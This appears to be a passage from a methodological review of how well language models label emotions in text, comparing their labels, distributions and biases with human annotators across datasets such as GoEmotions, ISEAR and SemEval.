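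Three years of progress probably did more for reading emotion than these scores suggest, and the reference labels may hide some of the improvement. CARER's labels come from hashtags removed from the text the models are given, so a model that reads emotion better scores no higher on tweets whose remaining words don't suggest the hashtag's emotion. Unlike the zero-shot models, RoBERTa was trained on tweets labeled the same way, so it could learn which words tend to come with which hashtags, whether or not those words express the emotion. Its score of 71.6 shows that the hashtags are fairly predictable, but not that it understands the tweets better than Claude Opus 5 does. The ranking of the zero-shot models is also uncertain evidence of how well they read emotion, because the tweets have been public for years and some models may have been trained on them.

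Results are more favourable on datasets with human labels. Piccolo and colleagues used ten test sets, including GoEmotions and the SemEval tweets. They kept only texts with exactly one of four emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear), which makes the task easier than the original ones. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna zero-shot with its reasoning turned off and compared it with a small multilingual model that they fine-tuned on each dataset in turn.

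| Test set | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | Small model, fine-tuned on the same dataset | Small model, fine-tuned on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval tweets (English) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| EmoEvent tweets (English) | 78.9 | 76.4 | 62.3 |
| GoEmotions (English) | 56.3 | 77.8 | 51.7 |
| BRIGHTER Reddit posts (German) | 85.4 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.6 | 71.7 | 55.3 |

On average, GPT-6 Luna scored about one point below the model fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the true gap could be as large as four points. The fine-tuned model scored 16 points lower when it was trained on a different dataset, so much of what it learned was evidently specific to one dataset's topics, style and annotator habits. The last column represents the situation of a researcher with new texts and no labels, for whom the zero-shot model is the better choice.

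GoEmotions is the exception, with fine-tuning ahead by more than 21 points. It has by far the largest training set, with about 25,000 comments. Piccolo and colleagues also had to merge its fine-grained emotions into the four broad ones. A fine-tuned model can learn the boundaries of the merged groups from examples, while a zero-shot model gets only a short description of each group.

The variation between datasets matters more than the average score. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, GPT-6 Luna could score anywhere from 24 points below to 21 points above a model fine-tuned for that dataset. A published score for one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the score on another, so researchers need to label a test sample of their own texts.

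Scores also depend on the label set. In *From Text to Emotion* (Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2024), GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 73.9 with the 7 emotions of ISEAR, 51.1 with the 11 of SemEval and 37.5 with the 28 labels of GoEmotions. Fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, scored 72.6, 54.8 and 52.1. GPT-6 Luna had only four GoEmotions labels to choose from, so the 19-point gap between its 56.3 and GPT-4's 37.5 doesn't measure how much models have improved.

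*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labeled emotions in 1,800 Persian social media texts with an accuracy of 80.9% and a macro-F1 of 81, at a total cost of $0.39. The two measures are close because the set was balanced, with 300 texts for each of six emotions. They would usually differ more in a natural sample, where some emotions are rare.

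### When evaluators see both labels

All these scores treat the human label as correct when it differs from the model's. Niu and colleagues tested that assumption with a blind comparison. They sampled 500 texts each from ISEAR, SemEval and GoEmotions, oversampling rarer emotions in the last two. They then removed the texts that GPT-4's content filter had blocked and those where GPT-4's labels exactly matched the human labels, which left 990.

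They then recruited 59 evaluators online, all native speakers of American English living in the United States. Each evaluator judged 50 texts, and nearly every text got three evaluations. Evaluators first said whether they felt confident they could describe the emotion. They then saw GPT-4's labels and the human labels in random order, without being told which were which. They rated from 1 to 7 how accurately each reflected the writer's emotion, then had to choose one.

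Evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the human labels in 62% of votes (60.7% on ISEAR, 58.2% on SemEval and 66.4% on GoEmotions). Of the 59 evaluators, 53 preferred GPT-4 on most of their texts, three preferred the human labels and three were evenly split. Evaluators also rated GPT-4's labels higher. They gave the human labels a 3 or lower in 24.3% of cases and GPT-4's in 15.1%, and they called the human labels totally accurate in 19.2% of cases and GPT-4's in 29.8%.

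*From Text to Emotion* found a similar result in an earlier, smaller comparison. Four students judged texts for which GPT-4 and the human annotators had chosen entirely different labels, and they preferred GPT-4's labels for 62% to 71% of the texts, depending on the dataset. They also preferred the emotion words GPT-4 chose freely to those it chose from a list, 65% of the time on ISEAR and 74% on SemEval, but only 55% on GoEmotions. Some of GPT-4's poor labels may therefore come from short lists that lacked the right word.

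These results are good evidence that many of GPT-4's supposed errors are reasonable readings, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 is the better annotator. The 62% applies only to disputed texts. GPT-4 and the human labels matched exactly on about a third of the texts that GPT-4 had labelled, so over the whole sample the split would be about 42% for GPT-4, 26% for the human labels and 32% with no difference. Some disputes were minor, because lists that shared some but not all labels counted as different.

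The evaluators did not agree much with each other either. When two evaluators felt confident about a text, they preferred the same source 59.2% of the time. When three felt confident, all three preferred the same source 40.5% of the time. If everyone had voted at random with a 62% chance of choosing GPT-4, those figures would have been about 53% and 29%, so the observed agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.15. The overall preference for GPT-4 is clear because there were almost 3,000 votes, but we can't reliably tell from the votes on a single text which label is better.

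The GoEmotions raters were from India and were told to choose neutral if unsure, while the evaluators were American and saw finished labels. Different evaluators might have sided with the original raters more often, and a specific emotion may look more convincing than neutral once someone has suggested it.

The ISEAR result is the most revealing because the dataset's labels come from the writers, so on the disputed texts GPT-4's label differed from the emotion the writer reported. Evaluators were asked to judge how well each label reflected the writer's emotion, and 60.7% of their votes still went to GPT-4. Some writers may have chosen an odd word for their own feelings, but more likely, GPT-4 picked the emotion that most people, including the evaluators, would expect in such a situation. Preference votes therefore measure how plausible a label is to readers, not whether it matches what the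 writer felt.

### Does the model agree with people as well as people do?

If human labels are imperfect, it is fairer to test whether the model agrees with people as much as they agree with one another than to expect it to match their labels perfectly.

A majority vote is steadier than any one person's label because individual mistakes cancel out, so a model will usually agree with the majority more often than with a single annotator. Comparing the model with the majority, but people with each other in pairs, therefore favours the model. Comparing each person with a majority that includes their own vote favours the people.

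Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve this by comparing the model and one person with the same group of other people. Their test needs at least three human annotators and usually between 50 and 150 texts. It works as follows for single labels:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the label of the person set aside.
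2. Count the texts on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and those on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of texts gives two advantage probabilities, one for the model and one for the person.
3. Test whether the model's probability is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
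4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the model passed. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes overall.

The test in step 3 is a paired t-test. For each text, d is 1 if only the person has the advantage, −1 if only the model has it, and 0 for a tie. With n texts, the average of d written as d̄ and its standard deviation as s, the statistic is:

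t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose that over 100 texts the model is closer to the other annotators on 15, the person is closer on 20 and they tie on 65. The model's advantage probability is 80% and the person's is 85%, so d̄ is 0.05, and s is about 0.59. With the allowance for experts, t is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.059, or about −2.5, and the model passes against this person (p is below 0.01). With the allowance for crowd workers, t is about −0.8 and it fails. Passing therefore shows that the model is not much worse than a person, given how much cheaper it is, but not that it is better.

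Calderon and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and the results differed sharply from a ranking by accuracy. In one dataset, crowd workers chose the relationship between two words from a list of 16. GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time but still passed, because two workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. In another, experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. A fixed threshold such as 60% accuracy would have wrongly rejected GPT-4o on the first dataset and wrongly accepted it on the second.

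Annotators don't name emotions in any of the ten datasets. The closest is LGBTeen, in which four experts judged the emotional support that language models had offered queer teenagers. Pairs of experts agreed 69% of the time. Zero-shot GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 63% of the time and beat three of the four experts, so it passed the test. But it failed when the allowance, ε, was set to 0.1, however many texts the test used. When Calderon and colleagues split the task into its ten aspects, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the others, which tended to need more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of the context.

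Results on small samples also vary a lot with the prompt. Over repeated draws of three experts and 100 LGBTeen items, GPT-4o's average winning rate was 0.55. Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced it to 0.03, even though such examples helped most models on most datasets. The test therefore has to use exactly the same prompt as the full labeling run.

For an emotion project with crowd workers, the test would take three people and about 150 texts, or 450 human labels. That is far less work than labelling tens of thousands of texts by hand, but the result depends on how well the three people label. A mediocre model can beat careless annotators. If the annotators disagree widely because the texts are ambiguous, the comparison becomes so noisy that even a good model may fail. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and, when agreement is low, using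 more texts and an allowance below 0.1.

Another problem is that the ideal annotator under this test always gives the majority's answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that such a model has an advantage probability of 100%. It would never choose a minority reading, however reasonable, so passing the test doesn't show that a model reproduces the full spread of human answers or knows what writers felt. On the crowd-enVent account of the aunt's funeral, a model that answered sadness would tie with all five readers, while a model that gave the writer's own answer, pride, would lose.

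The test also works best when the same people label all the texts, which is rare in large crowdsourced collections. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't need the same people to label every text. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts with a few human labels each, replaces one human label per text with the model's, and checks whether the labels agree about as well as when all of them were human. About 100 texts are often enough. On real datasets, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

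### Experts, crowd workers and models on empathy

The choice of human annotators matters as much as the choice of statistic. Kumar and colleagues compared three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The annotators rated the supportive replies on 21 questions from four frameworks, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or asked them to say more. Rating replies is a different task from naming an emotion, but it needs similar judgement about feelings, and few studies of emotion labels have included both experts and crowd workers.

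The median weighted kappa was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers. (Kumar and colleagues give 0.20 for the crowd in their discussion, but their full results support 0.33.) The three models gave similar ratings, so the main analysis used only Gemini, with worked examples in its prompt. The result is therefore not zero-shot, and it applies to GPT-4o only indirectly.

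Gemini's score of 0.60 does not show that it was as reliable as an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with each other in pairs but compared Gemini with the median rating of all three, which is more stable than one expert's ratings. That difference probably explains some of Gemini's apparent equality with the experts. The comparison between Gemini and the crowd is fairer because both were measured against the same median, and Gemini scored far higher.

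Gemini did best on the questions where the experts agreed with each other, which tended to concern things visible in the text, such as questions and advice. Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed their emotions. The experts agreed with each other moderately well on dismissal (0.35 to 0.51), so the question's ambiguity doesn't fully explain Gemini's low agreement with them.

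The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the other three saw it as validating, encouraging or understanding.

Kumar and colleagues also show how much F1 depends on the scale. The experts' average F1 score was 63.9 on questions with three possible ratings and 32.0 on questions with seven, partly because F1 counts a near miss as a complete miss. Converting ratings to yes or no doesn't solve this. The crowd's F1 score on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted ranged from 45 to 95, depending on the cutoff the researchers chose. Weighted kappa or alpha is therefore a better choice than F1 for intensity ratings.

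For one of the four frameworks, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of its nine questions, crowd workers agreed with these people more closely than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers and the people who shared their problems may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would raise their agreement even if the crowd workers had no real insight. Even so, the experts agreed well with one another but poorly with the people whose feelings were in question, so a model that learns to match experts may also agree poorly with those people.

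## Comparing the model with the spread of human answers

Suppose five people read two comments and choose between sadness, anger and fear. For "We had to put our dog down this morning", all five choose sadness. For "They cancelled my visa appointment again", three choose sadness and two choose anger. A majority vote labels both comments sadness. A model that answers anger is scored as equally wrong on both, although two of the five people also chose anger for the visa comment. The vote also distorts totals. In a thousand comments like the second one, 40% of the individual answers would be anger, but none of the majority labels would be.

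Researchers can keep all the human answers as a distribution (here 60% sadness, 40% anger and 0% fear) instead of taking a vote, and compare it with the distribution of a model's answers.

### Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the labels. If p_k is the share of answers that chose label k, the entropy is:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Labels that nobody chose add nothing to the entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 for an even split between two labels and 1.58 for an even split between three. For the visa comment it is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or 0.97. Entropy doesn't depend on which emotions people chose, so a 60/40 split between joy and fear has the same value.

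Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the entropy of their average, m, minus the average of their entropies:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Suppose that a model labels the visa comment ten times, answering sadness eight times and fear twice:

| | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Entropy |
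|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.971 |
| Ten runs of the model | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.722 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.157 |

The divergence is 1.157 − (0.971 + 0.722) / 2, or about 0.31. If the model had answered sadness all ten times, the divergence would have been lower, at 0.24, even though the model's entropy would have been 0 and the people were split. Researchers need both entropy and divergence because a model can be about as uncertain as people are, but between the wrong emotions.

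### Forty answers per comment

Inoshita and colleagues used both to compare four zero-shot models with the annotators of GoEmotions. They drew 2,000 comments: 500 on which all the annotators agreed, 1,000 on which they partly agreed, and 500 on which no two shared a label. Each model labelled every comment 40 times, ten at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The prompt listed the 28 labels and asked for all that applied. For comparison, they included a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions and used its probabilities directly.

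| Model | Divergence, all comments | Divergence, annotators agreed | Divergence, no shared label | Correlation between human and model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.10 | Not reported | 0.47 |

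The zero-shot models' answers differed greatly from the annotators' even on comments where the annotators agreed. On such a comment, a model's divergence is 0.31 if half of its answers match the agreed emotion, and about 0.55 if a quarter do.

But a model can reach a divergence of 0.31 even if it gives the same answer every time. If every annotator chose gratitude and the model returned "gratitude, joy" in all 40 runs, half of its distribution would be on joy. This probably happened often. The rates for individual emotions in the full results suggest GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama listed roughly 0.6 to 1.0 more emotions per comment than the annotators did, while Qwen listed only about 0.1 more. Some of the gap may therefore come from the instruction to select all that apply, and asking for the main emotion might have reduced it. Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower divergence to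 caution rather than a better grasp of how people disagree, since it chose neutral more often than the annotators did.

RoBERTa's advantage is also hard to interpret because it was trained on these annotators' labels. Inoshita and colleagues drew their sample from the whole collection and don't mention excluding RoBERTa's training comments, so it may have been tested on some of them.

### Does a model's wavering mark ambiguous texts?

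Running a model several times and picking out the texts where its answers vary is only slightly better than choosing at random for finding ambiguous texts, because the model's entropy has a correlation of only about 0.22 with the entropy of human answers. If a team reviewed the fifth of comments with the highest model entropy, about 30% of them would be among the fifth that people dispute most, compared with 20% of a random selection. With RoBERTa's correlation of 0.47, it would be about 43%. These estimates assume that both entropies roughly follow bell curves.

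Part of this weak signal comes from single answers that list several emotions, rather than from variation between runs. At a temperature of 0, the runs are nearly identical, so almost all of the entropy must come from such answers. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was still 0.22 at that setting, compared with 0.21 at a temperature of 1. For this model, the number of emotions in one answer was about as informative as ten varied runs. Variation between runs helped with the other models, most of all Qwen, whose correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.21.

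The study therefore doesn't directly measure sampling consistency for prompts that allow only one label. Such prompts might give a clearer signal, because the model couldn't list two emotions instead of choosing one.

### How far to trust the comparison

Inoshita and colleagues chose half of their sample from the two extremes, full agreement and no agreement, which together make up a fifth of GoEmotions. This hardly affects the divergences, since weighting the three agreement groups by their shares of GoEmotions changes each zero-shot model's average by 0.01 or less. But it probably raises the correlations, because a sample with more extreme cases usually gives a higher correlation. In an ordinary sample of comments, the models' entropy would probably be an even weaker guide to human disagreement.

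A more serious problem is that three to five annotators give only a rough estimate of how people in general would answer. If 60% of all readers would choose sadness and 40% anger, three random readers would still all agree 28% of the time, making the comment look unambiguous. A model that returned exactly 60% and 40% would have an average divergence of about 0.09 from the answers of three random readers. This sampling error lowers every model's score, but it can't explain why the zero-shot models did so much worse than RoBERTa against the same annotators.

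*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives some idea of how many annotators would be enough. Kohli trained models on some of the labels for sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. About 10 labels per pair gave most of the improvement in matching the human distribution, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs were ambiguous. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so 28 emotions may require more labels.

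Repeated runs of one model also cannot replace a panel of different people. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the 40 answers only as an estimate of the model's own distribution. Repeated sampling may also miss some of the answers a model can produce. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 produced only two different destinations across 300 requests for a single destination for travellers from a particular airport. It produced about 35 when the whole distribution was requested once.

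Token probabilities don't closely match the spread of human answers either. Ma and colleagues compared Llama 3's probabilities with the shares of GoEmotions annotators who chose each of seven merged emotions. The differences added up to 1.27 per comment for the best method that needed no further training, 1.31 when the model's chosen labels were treated as certain, and 0.63 for a fine-tuned BERT.

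A panel of different models is a closer equivalent to a panel of people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three PhD students the same yes/no questions about political texts. The models disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the students. Disagreement between models is therefore a promising way to find ambiguous texts, although yes/no questions about politics are much simpler than choosing among 28 emotions.

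But in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 models matched the distribution of human answers only about as well as two to four random people would. Adding more models would have helped little, because the models tended to make the same errors. Agreement within a panel can also be a misleading sign of agreement with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had 42 models score texts in eight languages. On subjective questions, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as the agreement among people.

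### Asking the model how people would split

Researchers can also ask a model directly what share of annotators would choose a label, which differs from asking for its confidence. A model could report complete confidence that most annotators would choose sadness and still estimate that 40% would choose another label.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model directly for the spread of human answers with running it ten times, using data on hate speech, chatbot preferences and emotions (GoEmotions). The direct question's results correlated better with human disagreement in 95% of 120 comparisons. Repeated runs were usually better at predicting the majority label, so the best method depends on whether a researcher needs to estimate disagreement or predict that label.

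They also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, which had learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. For GoEmotions, they turned the labels into three yes/no questions, on whether a comment contains positive, negative or ambiguous emotions (a group that includes surprise and curiosity). These are the average correlations between predicted and actual disagreement on 1,000 comments:

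| Model | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, no reasoning | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning models | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Reasoning made little difference in this test, and a small fine-tuned model did better than all the other models. Ni and colleagues still conclude that the reasoning models are worse at predicting disagreement, mainly because they won only 18% of the comparisons in a second test, on texts where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. Forcing them to reason for longer didn't reliably help, though step-by-step reasoning did help the chat models.

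In that second test, the true share always lies between a third and two thirds, so a model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The average errors on the GoEmotions questions were all larger, at 22 to 29 points for chat models without reasoning, 19 to 24 with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 26 for the reasoning models. The test therefore favours models that hedge, whether or not they can tell which texts are disputed. Ni and colleagues' reading of the answers fits this. When DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions, V3 usually predicted more disagreement, while R1 tended to assume that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

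The 2026 studies collect similar numbers from the model and then train it to improve them. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen write out a probability for every emotion. On GoEmotions, the model's zero-shot Jensen-Shannon distance from the annotators' distributions was 0.68. The distance is normally the square root of the divergence, so this corresponds to a divergence of about 0.46, close to Qwen3-8B's 0.45 from repeated runs. Training the model on the annotators' distributions reduced the distance to between 0.45 and 0.47, or a divergence of roughly 0.2. Training it on majority labels reduced it only to 0.54.

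*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) asked two 8-billion-parameter models to label GoEmotions comments as positive or negative and give their confidence, then compared that confidence with the share of annotators who chose each answer. The zero-shot correlations were 0.60 and 0.66, much higher than 0.22, but they depend largely on whether the model picked the majority's answer. A model can do that even if its confidence doesn't reflect which comments people dispute. The average errors were 22 and 24 percentage points. Because the majority's average share was 75%, always giving 50% confidence would have produced an error of about 25 points. Training the models on how the annotators split reduced the errors to 13 and 15 points.

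### Correcting the model's distribution

Inoshita and colleagues tried to bring their models' answers closer to the annotators' without retraining the models. They fitted each correction on 1,600 of the comments, tested it on the other 400, and repeated this until every comment had been in a test group.

- **Temperature scaling** makes all of a model's distributions flatter or sharper by the same factor. (It adjusts the finished distributions and is separate from the temperature setting used to produce the answers.)
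- **Bias subtraction** calculates how much more often the model chooses an emotion than the annotators do, and subtracts that amount from the emotion's share on every comment.
- **Isotonic regression** learns a curve for each emotion that converts the model's share into a typical human share. If annotators chose disapproval only 20% of the time when the model gave it 60%, the curve would turn 60% into 20%. The curve can be flat or rise but never fall.

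| Average divergence | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Bias subtraction | 0.505 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models, reducing the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude and by 14% for Llama. Even for these models, it reduced the divergence on only 62% to 64% of the comments.

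Both bias subtraction and isotonic regression made Qwen worse. Inoshita and colleagues say its errors were already fairly balanced across emotions, leaving little systematic bias to remove. The harm probably comes from how the corrections work. Qwen's main bias was choosing neutral too often, by 16 percentage points. Subtracting 16 points from neutral on every comment lowers the neutral score even where the annotators chose neutral. Emotions that Qwen chose too rarely get a small addition on every comment, including those where nobody chose them. The other models had larger biases, so correcting them helped more than it hurt.

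Isotonic regression can cause similar damage because it fits each emotion separately to average human rates and may give small shares to many emotions at once. Temperature scaling was safer because Inoshita and colleagues tuned it to minimize the divergence itself, and it could leave the distributions almost unchanged if larger changes didn't help. It improved all four models, but only by 1% to 4%.

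No correction brought a zero-shot model close to RoBERTa's 0.30, and every correction requires comments with several human labels each. Someone with those labels could also train a small model on them. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on only 2,000 GoEmotions comments, and it predicted disagreement better than the best zero-shot model they tested.

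## Which emotions models report too often and which they miss

Label bias is a model's tendency to choose some emotions more often, and others less often, than human annotators do. Unlike mistakes in opposite directions, it does not cancel out when researchers count labels across a collection of texts, so it can change a study's conclusion about how angry or sad a group of people is.

### Counting labels and reading the errors

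The simplest check is to compare how often the model and the human annotators use each label on the same texts. Inoshita and colleagues subtract the human share from the model's. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, instead divides the model's count by the human count to get a bias ratio, so a ratio of 2 means the model uses the label twice as often as people do. The ratio is more useful for rare emotions, where a large relative error makes little difference in share.

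Matching counts don't show that the labels are right. If a model labels 50 angry texts sadness and 50 sad texts anger, both totals are correct but all 100 labels are wrong. A confusion matrix, with a row for each human label and a column for each model label, reveals these errors. The anger row shows how the model labelled the texts that people labelled anger, which gives its recall for anger. The anger column shows how people labelled the texts that the model labelled anger, which gives its precision. Dividing recall by precision gives the bias ratio.

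Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, tested seven models on 1,000 short scenes in which one event gives one person a positive emotion and another person a negative one. In one scene, a raffle board lists Maya as the winner and Lena as the runner-up, and Maya takes the prize while Lena argues with the staff. (The human labels are joy and anger.) GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes without using about seventy words and phrases that give emotions away, and two people labelled them. GPT-5.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 67.3. For the positive emotions, its recall and precision imply these counts:

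| Emotion | Human labels | GPT-5.5's labels | Bias ratio | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 221 | 502 | 2.3 | 95.9% | 42.2% |
| Pride | 166 | 203 | 1.2 | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Excitement | 187 | 155 | 0.8 | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Gratitude | 225 | 86 | 0.4 | 36.4% | 95.3% |
| Joy | 201 | 54 | 0.3 | 19.9% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.5 chose relief for half of the scenes. It found nearly all the real cases of relief, but more than half of its relief labels were wrong, mostly because it applied them to scenes of joy or gratitude. Its gratitude labels were almost always right, so they are useful for collecting examples of gratitude but not for measuring how common it is. The model's labels for negative emotions were closer to balanced, with ratios of labels to real cases from 0.7 for disgust to 1.3 for embarrassment.

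A confusion matrix needs an extra rule when texts have several labels. Niu and colleagues count each shared label as an agreement, then pair every human label that GPT-4 missed with every label that only GPT-4 chose. For example, people labelled one text admiration and joy, while GPT-4 labelled it joy, love and excitement. The matrix gains one agreement (joy) and two confusions (admiration with love, and admiration with excitement). If a model returns all the human labels and adds three more, this rule records no confusions, so researchers still need the plain label counts.

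### Too much disapproval

Inoshita and colleagues' results on GoEmotions show how much label bias varies between models. These are some of the largest differences between the models' shares and the annotators', in percentage points:

| Emotion | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 |
| Amusement | +9.7 | +15.3 | +9.0 | +2.1 |
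| Annoyance | +9.7 | +10.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Anger | +7.2 | +4.4 | +13.2 | +1.9 |
| Disgust | +3.2 | +2.5 | +12.8 | −0.4 |
| Neutral | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama all over-reported disapproval by a wide margin. Inoshita and colleagues also say all three under-reported neutral by 12 to 14 points, but in their full results the gap for Claude is only about 4 points. Qwen over-reported neutral.

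They conclude that the first three models are biased toward negative emotions. Some of the excess arises because these models listed more emotions per comment than the annotators did, but the extra labels were more often negative. In total, GPT-5.4-mini gave about 44 extra negative labels and 19 extra positive ones per 100 comments. Llama gave 68 and 42, and Claude 40 and 30. GoEmotions has 11 negative emotions and 12 positive ones, so the list doesn't explain the imbalance. The bias is clear for GPT-5.4-mini and Llama but weaker for Claude, which over-reported amusement almost as much as disapproval.

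Different instructions may explain part of the gap on neutral. The GoEmotions raters also used neutral when they were unsure, while the prompt told the models to choose it only if the comment expressed no specific emotion. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would still use neutral less often than the raters.

### Anger and its neighbours

In Niu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 labelled 260 ISEAR accounts as sadness when their writers had labelled them as anger, and did the reverse for only 27. If the seven emotions are about equally common among the 7,700 accounts, GPT-4 labelled nearly a quarter of the anger accounts as sadness.

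GPT-4's tendency to read anger as sadness varies by dataset. The imbalance had the same direction on SemEval, but was smaller and reversed on GoEmotions. Niu and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the differences depend on the dataset, the emotion and how people labelled the texts.

In other studies, models mistook anger for frustration or disgust, depending partly on which labels were available. *Beyond Text* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on dialogue with a label set that included frustration, and they labelled anger as frustration in 46.5% to 75.3% of cases. GPT-5-mini also labelled about 30% of the happy lines as excited, so it tended to choose a stronger label for happiness and a milder one for anger. In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional wording in quantitative problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 44% of the angry texts as disgust but almost never labelled disgusted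 texts as anger. Human annotators mistook anger for disgust less often, on 3 of 20 angry texts.

*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for older models, including GPT-3.5. On MELD, a set of television dialogue, they often labelled disgust as anger or neutral. Their F1 scores still looked respectable (0.60 to 0.75 on two of the three benchmarks) because the study weighted each label by how common it is, so errors on disgust, which is rare, had little effect.

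People also find some of these distinctions hard. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier annotation work in which disgust often overlapped with anger and even human annotators found surprise difficult. Confusing anger with disgust is therefore weaker evidence that a model has misread a text than confusing, say, anger with joy, which was less common in Niu and colleagues' results.

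### Missed trust

On EmoScene, the most common single error was missing trust. The annotators found trust in 48.1% of the 4,731 scenes, or about 2,280. Mistral-Nemo missed 2,020 of these and Llama-3.1-70B missed 694, with the other five models in between. (Kotaprolu and colleagues write that every model missed at least 1,133, which overlooks Llama-3.1-70B.)

In one scene, Keisha soothes a crying baby and offers to hold it while the flustered mother collects herself. The reference label is trust. Gemma-2-9B described Keisha as caring and helpful but answered no for trust, citing "no direct indication that Keisha feels trust". Kotaprolu and colleagues take this as a sign that models detect trust only when the text names it, while people show it through actions such as helping and listening.

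But many people would agree with Gemma. In everyday English, the mother is the one who trusts Keisha. The reference label makes sense under Plutchik's broader use of "trust", which includes acceptance. The annotators had a training session with definitions of the emotions, while the models' prompt had no definitions. Even with training, the annotators agreed less on trust than on any other emotion, with a kappa of 0.27 against an average of 0.43. Adding their definition to the prompt would show how much of the problem comes from the different meanings of the word.

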